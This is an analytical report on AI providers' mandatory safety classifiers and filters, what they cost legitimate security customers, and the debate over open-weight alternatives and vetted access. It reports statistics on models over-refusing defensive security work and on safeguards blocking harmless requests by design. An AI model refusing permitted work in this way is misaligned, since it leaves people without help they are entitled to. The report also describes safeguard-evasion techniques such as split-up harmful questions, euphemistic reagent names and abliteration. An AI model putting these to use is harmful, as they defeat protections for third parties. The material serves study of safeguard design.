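# What mandatory AI provider safeguards cost legitimate customers, and whether the costs drive them to open-weight models

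## How a provider's safety checks sit between an application and the model

Many businesses use a large language model that another company runs. Their software sends text to the model and receives its answers through an interface called an API. A company or developer that builds a product this way is called an integrator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all sell this kind of access and run safety checks on the traffic between the integrator's application and the model. The integrator can loosen some of these checks, and those it cannot turn off on its own are called mandatory safeguards.

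Providers run safety checks because a few customers may want to use a capable model to break into computers or make biological and chemical weapons. Providers also train their models to refuse such requests, but training alone does not reliably stop misuse, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current methods not robust enough. Providers therefore add checks outside the model. The main one is the classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and decides whether they fall into a prohibited category.

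### The path of one request

A hypothetical firm sells a code-review tool. One of its users pastes in a login function and asks whether an attacker could get past it. The tool adds a system prompt (the firm's standing instructions to the model) and other files from the user's project to the message, then sends it all to the provider.

Material the user never typed can therefore set off a check. Anthropic warns in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* that encoded strings, git commit hashes (the codes that label versions of a program) and long, intricate system prompts can trigger filters meant for weapons queries. All three resemble the disguises attackers use.

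The first check runs before the model writes anything. A provider can have a separate language model read the prompt, which is thorough but takes a lot of compute. Or it can use an activation probe, a very small model that uses the numbers the main model computes internally as it processes the text. Since the main model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that uses both. A probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a specially trained language model. The system then makes its decision from a weighted average of the two scores.

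If the request gets through, the model may still decline to answer because of its training. Otherwise it writes an answer, which many applications stream to the user while the output check runs. In Anthropic's system, the classifier checks the answer in small batches, always together with the prompt, because attackers had learned to exploit checks that looked at only one of the two. Some attackers scattered a harmful question across the functions of a codebase and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous reagents as food flavorings, so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Checking both makes sense, but it could cause trouble for a code-review tool, because its ordinary requests also contain a large codebase with a security question somewhere in it.

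When the output check flags a problem, the answer stops partway. In *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for integrators on its newer models, Anthropic tells them to discard the partial answer. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, sends text in segments until the filter finds prohibited content, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure sends the answer unfiltered and notes this in the response. OpenAI sometimes holds the answer back while it runs extra checks, then sends either all of it or none.

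An integrator can set up a fallback that sends a blocked request to a less capable model. On Anthropic's API, the integrator can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose based on the type of block, though for some types Anthropic recommends no fallback and the request stays blocked. For about an hour after a fallback, the API stores which model served the conversation and normally sends later turns straight to it, so one block early in a long session can leave the less capable model handling the rest.

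### Block, refusal and action against the account

The code-review tool may give no answer for any of three reasons, each with a different remedy, but the user sees the same result in every case.

A block comes from a classifier or filter outside the model, while a refusal comes from the model itself, usually as a text apology with or without a reason. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic's API reports blocks under the label "refusal". Mujtaba (2026), an Azure customer, describes a likely example in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*. The customer had set the filters for violence and self-harm to their most permissive ordinary level, but still got "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" when the application tried to book medical appointments, and asked Microsoft to investigate a false positive in the filters. But Azure returns an error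 for a blocked prompt and labels a filtered answer, so a plain apology more probably came from the model, whose refusals no filter setting controls. Fallback would not have helped much either, at least under Anthropic's design, where only a classifier's decision triggers it.

Safeguards can also alter an answer without blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering", in which the system can add instructions to the prompt to change the model's reply when a classifier flags a likely attempt to get spam or malware.

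Providers act against an account because of a pattern of requests over time, and this can affect even harmless requests. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation can also lose access temporarily for suspicious security traffic. If an integrator attaches a stable code, called a safety identifier, to each end user, OpenAI can suspend one person instead of the whole customer base. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers with zero data retention, whose requests it does not store, presumably because it has less to review afterwards.

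OpenAI introduced a milder measure with the GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026. After a run of requests that looked risky, it could apply extra checks to everything an account sent, including requests unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the user broke the rules.

### What customers can adjust

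Azure gives the most detailed set of controls. Its filters sort text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grade its severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, they block text graded medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can change this threshold separately for prompts and answers, so a publisher of crime fiction could allow medium-severity violence and block only high-severity violence. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones.

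Google separates adjustable checks from fixed ones more sharply. Developers using the Gemini API set their own thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and Google's *Safety settings* lists these filters as off by default. Nobody outside Google can change the other layer of checks. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms this fixed layer covers.

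OpenAI and Anthropic offer no comparable setting for their cybersecurity and biology classifiers. An OpenAI customer can supply safety identifiers and add screening with the free moderation tool described in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*. An Anthropic customer can choose what happens after a block. Customers of either company can change the threshold only by applying to one of the programmes that loosen safeguards for vetted users.

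The adjustable controls mostly cover offensive or upsetting content, where a business can fairly judge what suits its own audience. Providers keep control of the safeguards on hacking and weapons, where the harm would fall on third parties. A novelist may therefore find the setting they need, but a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, will not.

### Why any threshold stops harmless requests

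A classifier gives each request a score, and the system acts when the score exceeds a threshold the provider has picked. No threshold perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, because the owner of a login page and the person planning to break into it can ask the same question in the same words. Much of this work is dual use, meaning it serves both protective and harmful ends. Anthropic says that legitimate penetration testing and exploit development differ from the harmful kind in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request rarely proves who is doing the work or whether they are authorised.

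Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of three kinds of error: ordinary prompts wrongly flagged (weight 50), attacks missed (weight 5), and harmless security prompts wrongly flagged, such as a request to explain the 2017 Equifax breach (weight 2). The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of short harmless security prompts, and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts.

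They first gave missed attacks a weight of only 1, then raised it to 5 because far too many attacks got through. With the weight at 1, the same probe design wrongly flagged only 2.0% of the harmless security prompts but missed 16.7% of the attacks. Compared with a weight of 5, it wrongly flagged about five fewer harmless prompts in every hundred and missed about eight more attacks in every hundred. These results come from test sets, so they don't show the rates that Gemini's customers encounter.

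A provider that worries more about missing an attack than about angering customers will deliberately block a range of requests that are probably harmless. This range is called the safety margin. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, launched that June, than for any earlier release. The margin also protects against some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick the safeguards. A jailbreak that weakens the safeguards slightly may unlock only requests in the margin, while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

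The margin could be very wide. The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model, as he recounts in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

That was a false block, which stops a harmless request that the rules permit. Fable 5's classifiers also stopped penetration testing, but Anthropic had intentionally blocked such work until it had better ways to identify trustworthy users. An honest penetration tester loses the same amount of time either way. But a more accurate classifier would prevent only false blocks, because the others follow from policy and will remain until the policy changes.

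*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that rewriting the rules behind the biology classifier and retraining it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Safeguards can also become stricter. For the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there.

All of this is harder because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. The classifier then blocks about 10 harmful requests (0.99 × 10) and about 500 harmless ones (0.0005 × 999,990). About 98% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier wrongly blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. If the false-block rate were ten times lower, harmless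 blocks would still outnumber harmful ones by five to one. The two would be equal only at a rate of about 0.001%, which is the share of harmful requests in the traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Both figures count warranted and unwarranted blocks together, so neither is a false-block rate.

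### What an average conceals

An overall rate is also a poor guide to how often any particular customer is blocked. Suppose that security work makes up 0.1% of a provider's traffic and that the classifier blocks 40% of it and nothing else. Out of a million requests, 1,000 concern security and 400 of those are blocked. The overall rate is 0.04%, lower than in the previous example, and the provider can truthfully report that it blocks fewer than one request in two thousand. But a security firm that loses two requests in every five will find the product unusable. These numbers are also illustrative, but real error rates are uneven too, partly by design. Kramár and colleagues weighted errors on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as errors on harmless security prompts, and the two error rates differed by a factor of nearly ten.

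The false-block rate also depends on whether it is counted per request or per task, because a software agent can make hundreds of requests in one task. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being falsely blocked, a task of 200 requests would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one false block. Real blocks cluster by subject, so the risk would be lower for most tasks and much higher for a few.

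When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The security company CovertSwarm replied in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone doing security work, "that 5% is the job." CovertSwarm sells such work and so has an interest in the matter, but independent testers also found that the safeguards affected some kinds of work much more than others. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the share of fallbacks varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

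## Three views of the costs and who should bear them

Anthropic offered its 5% figure as reassurance, but CovertSwarm read it as an admission. In the wider argument over mandatory safeguards, people also often agree on the facts but disagree about whose losses matter. Providers accept that they will block some harmless requests in order to release a powerful model early. Many security professionals reply that the safeguards slow down law-abiding customers and barely hinder attackers. A third view is that nobody can tell what a person intends from the text of a request, so access should depend on who is asking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all combine the first view with the third.

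### Release early, refine later

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic hoped to offer everyone a model of that class once it had strong enough safeguards, and on 9 June it did so with Claude Fable 5. From the company's side, the alternative to a heavily safeguarded Fable 5 was a longer wait for everybody. At the launch Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". On biology and chemistry, it said it wanted Fable 5 out as soon as was safe, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and it sent most requests on those subjects to an older model.

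As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider can release a model today with safeguards that trigger in 5% of sessions, or wait three months for safeguards that make no mistakes. If it releases today, customers can use the new model in 95% of their sessions during those three months instead of in none, and the provider can still install the better safeguards when they are ready. Early release is then better for nearly every customer and worse for none, provided that blocked customers end up no worse off than before the launch and that the safeguards do improve.

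Anthropic addresses the first condition with fallback. When safeguards blocked a request to Fable 5, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, so the customer received about what they would have got the day before Fable 5 launched. Anthropic reasonably calls this a far better experience than an outright refusal. But the switch is automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. According to Anthropic's billing guide for fallback, API integrators get it only if they turn it on.

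In sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. These made up more than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. The remaining share, under 5%, includes warranted blocks, so in that respect it overstates the harm to honest customers. A session with one interrupted request also counts the same as one with mostly interrupted requests. At a rate of 5%, a developer who opened ten sessions a day would meet a fallback about every two days.

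Anthropic's record on the second condition, improvement after launch, is mixed. It sharply cut biology fallbacks, but in cybersecurity the problem initially got worse. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Before Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the company trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The next model, Fable 5.1, had an even wider safety margin.

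This episode can also support the providers' case. Every customer lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, including people who had never asked it a security question. If a government can withdraw a model over one bypass, a provider that blocks too little risks all its customers' access, and a wide margin helps protect that access.

OpenAI made a similar trade-off with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 after delaying parts of the work for several weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI told customers to expect "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. It warned that the checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The burden falls unevenly here too. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

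OpenAI also promised to calibrate the checks after launch, and it has some evidence that safety and precision can improve together. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. That result covers the model's own refusals, but the classifiers around it can still affect customers.

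Google was slower to release its own most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. At the end of September it withheld the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A select group of cyber defenders got it first, without guardrails, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Ordinary customers faced no false blocks on Argon in those first days because they could not use it. Google's general policy still resembles that of the other two companies. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits it to mitigations in proportion to a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* warns developers that its adjustable filters may occasionally block benign content.

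The providers have a commercial stake in this view because releasing a model earlier brings in revenue earlier. One of Fable 5's classifiers also screens for distillation, the large-scale use of a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic says it worries that such copies would circulate without safeguards, but the classifier also protects the company's business.

### The "safety penalty"

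To judge what safeguards cost a blocked customer, providers compare the customer's capabilities with what they were before the new model launched, while critics compare them with an attacker's. A security team that still has last month's model has lost nothing by the first comparison, but by the second it may be falling behind attackers.

David Bianco, a security researcher at Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the networking company Cisco, named this cost in *The safety penalty* (August 2026). Bianco uses the title phrase for the friction that arises when guardrails meant to protect the general public obstruct legitimate security work. (Guardrails is a common word for safeguards, and Bianco uses "refusal" for blocks as well.) Most security teams can't afford to build and run a leading model, so they rent one from a handful of providers. When a team asks the model to untangle disguised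 malware or explain a working exploit, the provider's filters may treat the request as an attack. The analyst then has to do the job by hand, perhaps while an intruder is still inside the network.

Bianco argues that attackers face no such penalty, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have far fewer restrictions than the leading American APIs. Anyone who wants even fewer restrictions can use "abliteration", a technique that removes the safety training from a downloaded model.

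Bianco concedes that a few months earlier, the leading hosted models were so far ahead that defenders were better off using them despite the interruptions. Since then, by Bianco's account, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest hosted models have tighter guardrails. Defenders who use hosted models therefore put up with restrictions for little advantage.

Bianco proposes "operational sovereignty" as the remedy, which means that the organisation using an AI system has the final say over what the system may do. It differs from data sovereignty, which concerns where data is stored and how it is treated. In *The story behind the intelligence*, Cisco Talos recommends that security teams first measure how often their models refuse them. They can then consider private infrastructure, a hosted open-weight model, or a hybrid that sends refused prompts to an unrestricted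 local model.

Operational sovereignty still includes safeguards. In a follow-up newsletter for Cisco Talos, *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, Bianco places them in the customer's own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. There the security team could set limits to suit the threats it faces, and an authorised person could lift a limit temporarily. Bianco also worries that an adversary could deliberately disrupt an investigation. He doesn't explain how, but an attacker could presumably plant text in malware to trigger the defender's filters.

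Much of this argument depends on how far hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones. The larger the lead, the more safeguards deny attackers, but the more a blocked defender loses by switching to an open-weight model. Bianco's case is most persuasive when the lead is moderate, so that open-weight models are good enough for attackers but hard for an ordinary security team to set up during an incident. Bianco thinks most organisations are in this position.

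Bianco's employer stands to gain from publicising the problem. Talos sells incident-response services, and Cisco sells equipment for the private infrastructure that operational sovereignty would require. But the incident-response business also means that Bianco's colleagues do the kind of work that filters interrupt.

Clement Delangue has a more direct grievance as chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open-weight models. After OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face said that refusals by commercial models had forced it to investigate with a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. The complaint is first-hand, but it also promotes Hugging Face's business, which benefits when dissatisfied customers turn to open-weight models.

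Andrew Ng, who founded the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks the same incident showed that open models make cyber defence easier. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. But his letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend much more on the person holding it than on how the maker built it. He would therefore put more weight on responsible use than on "safe" models. He also accuses proprietary providers of stoking fear to win regulation that hampers their open-weight rivals. Ng's own businesses do better when capable models are cheap and open. DeepLearning.AI teaches people to build with AI, and AI Fund, which he also runs, creates start-ups.

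Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and author, goes further than Bianco or Ng. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he argues that every attempt at control is futile, including blocked queries, restricted user lists, export controls and pauses in research. A smaller, cheaper model in a sophisticated harness can match a leading one, and Schneier cites the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities this way. Kimi K3 is free to download and, in his judgement, rivals its American competitors. Any technical lead American companies have amounts to a few months, and most controls don't reach models that people run on their own machines.

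Schneier also argues that software written with the help of today's models will be attacked with future ones, so defenders need the best models available at any time. On this view, a rule that keeps those models from defenders does damage for as long as the software lasts. Schneier also reports a small false block, in which Fable 5 wouldn't edit the essay because of its subject and passed the job to a weaker model.

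Of the four, Schneier has the least obvious financial interest in the outcome. He has long worked as a writer and academic, and as a security architect at Inrupt, a data-privacy company that doesn't depend on loosely guarded models. But "futile" is too strong, because a control that holds attackers back for only a few months may still be worth having if defenders use those months to repair their software. Google makes this argument for its restricted releases. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes early access as an "adaptation window" in which trusted organisations can harden their systems.

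These four critics have much wider support. While Fable 5 was suspended, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the US government to reverse its restrictions. They were criticising the government, but they shared the critics' objection that defenders would lose tools that adversaries would keep. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said that the prompts in them supported defensive work. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, she also predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new classifier confirmed her prediction by wrongly blocking more routine coding.

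Anthropic's own tests showed that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no special danger. A critic could answer that, in this case, the margin kept paying customers from using a capability that any attacker could get elsewhere.

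### Judging the person as well as the request

The third view starts from dual use. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* calls dual use inherent in cyber capabilities, and Anthropic also sees it in advanced biology. An attacker and a defender can send the same words, so the provider needs information from outside the text to tell them apart.

A simple calculation shows why identity could supply it. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage from answering a harmful request and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If a provider judges answering one harmful request to be as bad as blocking 10,000 harmless ones, it should block whenever the odds that a request is harmful are greater than 1 to 10,000.

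If, for example, 1 in 1,000 of the unidentified people who ask for a working exploit are attackers, the provider should block the request. If the provider has checked a group of security professionals and only 1 in 100,000 of their identical requests are harmful, it should answer them. These numbers are invented, but they show that a provider can treat the same words differently without being inconsistent. The approach could fail if attackers stole enough approved accounts to send 1 in 5,000 of the group's requests, in which case the provider should go back to blocking.

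The principle can tighten safeguards too. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use help to users flagged as potentially high risk, while keeping its normal limits for everyone else. This spares most honest customers some refusals, but honest customers whose work looks suspicious get more of them.

A company can accept that text doesn't reveal intent without checking identities. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, noted that models see limited context and often can't distinguish malign intent from curiosity. It concluded that its model should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, with extra emphasis on refusing help with weapons. When a request is ambiguous, a provider can give the user the benefit of the doubt, as xAI mostly did, or withhold it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Identity checks appeal to people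 who think that giving it is too dangerous and that withholding it burdens legitimate customers too much.

In February 2026, OpenAI paired stronger baseline safeguards for all users with a pilot that gave defenders broader access (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). OpenAI has conceded elsewhere that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all cyber misuse without severely impairing defensive work. A provider that accepts this has to decide which customers to take the remaining risk with, and vetted customers are the obvious choice. In *Fairwind Program*, Google DeepMind similarly argues that models which help people find and fix vulnerabilities become a powerful threat "in the wrong hands".

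Supporters of identity-based access disagree about how many people should have it. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI published a plan that argued for giving advanced models to trusted defenders widely, under tighter controls, instead of restricting them to a few approved organisations. Five months later OpenAI opened Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers first, promising to expand access afterwards. The change suggests that providers trust fewer users as their models grow more dangerous.

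Schneier dislikes the approach because providers choose who gets access. He guesses that Hugging Face lacked special access because it is an American company with French origins. Providers tend to give access first to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology companies, whose importance is easy to demonstrate. A freelance penetration tester or a small foreign security firm may be just as honest but have much more trouble proving it.

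Providers also have a commercial reason to like this arrangement. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical revenue stream. Google offers its programme to its own cloud customers, among others. Vetting lets a provider sell its most valuable functions to large organisations while withholding them from the public.

### Where the views part

Under the providers' approach, customers in security and biology give up some of a new model's usefulness so that everyone else can have it early and the public is safer. Bianco would let each organisation set its own limits, which would relieve those customers of this loss but leave outsiders relying on the organisation's judgement. With identity checks, people who qualify can avoid the loss by going through an application process, while those who don't qualify still bear it.

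**The size of the burden and who bears it.** Providers cite an average over all sessions, while their critics describe an analyst who is interrupted while dealing with an intruder in the network. Both can be right, and weighing them requires block rates for particular kinds of work and an estimate of the harm each interruption does. Duration matters too, because a customer might reasonably accept a few bad weeks after a launch but have less reason to accept them if every new model arrives with a wider safety margin.

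**Whether safeguards have to be opaque.** A detailed explanation of a block would help both honest customers and attackers rephrase their requests. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. But the risk of helping attackers doesn't justify withholding all information. Anthropic says it tells users when another model has answered, yet *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. Cisco Talos fears that a provider's update could break a security team's workflow overnight without notice. A provider could announce that a filter has changed without revealing how to get past it.

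Verification works only if it admits most honest specialists quickly and keeps attackers from borrowing their credentials. Even simple facts about a customer can be difficult to establish. When the export controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, it shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's purpose is harder to check than nationality. When an integrator builds an application on the model, the provider may know the integrator but nothing about the person using the application.

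**Whether customers leave.** Bianco expects dissatisfied security teams to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and thinks such models are now good enough. Google's Four Flynn thinks the choice is harder, because smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs and teams have to build their own tools around them. Their views are similar, since Bianco admits that most organisations couldn't switch at short notice. Customers may also leave for reasons unrelated to blocks. Ng notes that when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, it kept its sensitive logs and credentials on its own machines, an advantage that a provider couldn't match even with a perfectly accurate classifier.

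**Whether leaving adds danger.** Ng argues that wider use of open models makes the world safer because it strengthens defence. A provider can reply that it can't monitor for misuse or suspend users on a model it doesn't run. But Google concedes in its framework that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, and it considers this when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It also acknowledges that some mitigations protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones. By that reasoning, strict safeguards are easiest to defend for abilities that only the leading hosted models have, and the case for them weakens as open-weight models catch up.

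## How often legitimate security work is blocked

Defenders and attackers can send a model the same words because much of their work is the same. Penetration testers imitate criminals because a gentler test wouldn't show whether a real attack would succeed. Even a firm that only scans its own code produces a list of weaknesses, and an attacker would start with the same list.

Outsiders can tell a deliberate block from a mistaken one only if the provider says what it meant to stop. Anthropic did so for Fable 5 after the model returned in July 2026.

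### Four categories of security work

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do | Who needs it for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; servers that control infected machines; ways to evade antivirus software | Block all of it | Defenders regularly use a few of these techniques, such as evasion |
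| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness); gaining higher privileges on a system | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users | Penetration testers and other professional attackers, daily |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding weaknesses that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Most security teams |
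| Benign | Secure coding; log analysis; incident response; taking malware apart | Allow it | Nearly every security team, and many ordinary programmers |

The low-risk category overlaps heavily with the safety margin, which is why Anthropic blocks much of this work without finding it very worrying.

The safeguards block most of a penetration tester's work by design, but in principle they should not block someone who investigates break-ins. Anthropic accepts that any blocks on benign work are likely to be false positives. In practice, one person often does both kinds of work. After a break-in, an investigator may take apart the malware, which Anthropic lists as benign. The investigator may then try the intruder's exploit on a test machine to see which other systems are at risk, and that work falls in the high-risk category.

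Anthropic split the search for vulnerabilities, the weaknesses an attacker could use, across two categories. Fable 5 was supposed to help find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find, and to block searches for the rest. This reasoning is sound, because the block withholds only what attackers can't get elsewhere. But developers can't know before a scan which kind it will find, and the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

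Later models have a simpler rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks users from searching compiled binaries, the form in which computers run software, because attackers more commonly search binaries. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The rule suits a company checking its own code better than one checking software it has bought, since vendors often supply only the binary.

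### A test on student defenders

The list describes only intentions, so measuring what defenders actually lose requires a large set of their requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The answers came from three models released in 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

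The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These figures include outright refusals, polite deflections (such as advice to consult a professional) and answers too general to act on.

Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response, and none about log analysis. Campbell and colleagues explain that the riskiest-sounding work has the most in common with attacks. That fits malware analysis well, but it does not easily explain why the models most often refused hardening, which is among the most clearly protective jobs in security.

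Requests that contained at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest. Most refused requests, however, contained none of these words. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the students' 2,390 requests contained one, and that fewer than 40 of those were among the 291 refused.

Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole text as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in overall meaning, and that resemblance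 is harder for defenders to avoid than a few suspicious words.

Surprisingly, models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The models may have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make them falsely. Alternatively, students may have been more likely to mention authorization when their requests sounded harmful. To separate these explanations, Campbell and colleagues removed the mentions of authorization and resubmitted the requests, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the wording itself caused some of the refusals, although chance may have contributed, since models can answer the same request differently on a second attempt.

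The refusal rate reached 50% for requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of authorization. This is the weakest figure in the work, because the other percentages imply that it rests on only about ten requests.

Attackers can easily claim to have permission, so a model has good reason to ignore such claims. Refusing more often because of them is worse than ignoring them, since it penalizes honest people for being open. Newer models may instead accept these claims too readily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and treated this as a fault.

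### How far the numbers can be trusted

Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help" and "could be used for". A helpful answer may well contain the second phrase, because an explanation of a security setting often mentions what an attacker could do with it. This might account for part of the surprisingly high refusal rate for hardening.

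Three of the researchers checked the software's refusal counts by labelling 200 answers by hand. The software counted 50% of these answers as refusals, while the researchers counted 35%, and they agreed on 80% of the answers. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

That doesn't quite follow. The percentages imply that 35 of the 100 flagged answers in the sample were not refusals, and that 5 of the 100 unflagged answers were. The full set had 291 flagged answers and 2,099 unflagged ones. At the same error rates, about 102 of the flagged answers would be false alarms, but the software would also have missed about 105 real refusals, so the total would barely change. Five misses are too few for a firm estimate, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 12.2%. The comparisons between tasks are less reliable than the total, because false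 alarms are probably concentrated in subjects where answers naturally include warnings.

The vocabulary comparison has a different weakness. Campbell and colleagues describe requests with and without attack words as equivalent in meaning, but the students wrote both kinds themselves, for whatever they needed at the time. Someone who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from someone who doesn't. The ratio of 2.72 between the two refusal rates therefore doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the request's difficulty.

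Counting every request as legitimate defence is also generous. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. Anthropic's list puts attacks on passwords in the high-risk category, so a refusal there could reflect a deliberate policy, even though the student was presumably honest, as most penetration testers are.

For a customer in late 2026, the study's biggest limitation is that it measured refusals by three old models and not blocks by a provider's classifiers. Models have changed since then, but not all in the same direction. In general tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 refused harmless requests about as rarely as any of its recent models. On security tasks in its coding agent, Claude Code, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused malicious ones much more reliably.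 A defender today may well face fewer refusals than the students did but more classifier blocks, so the 12.2% can't be used as an estimate of the two combined.

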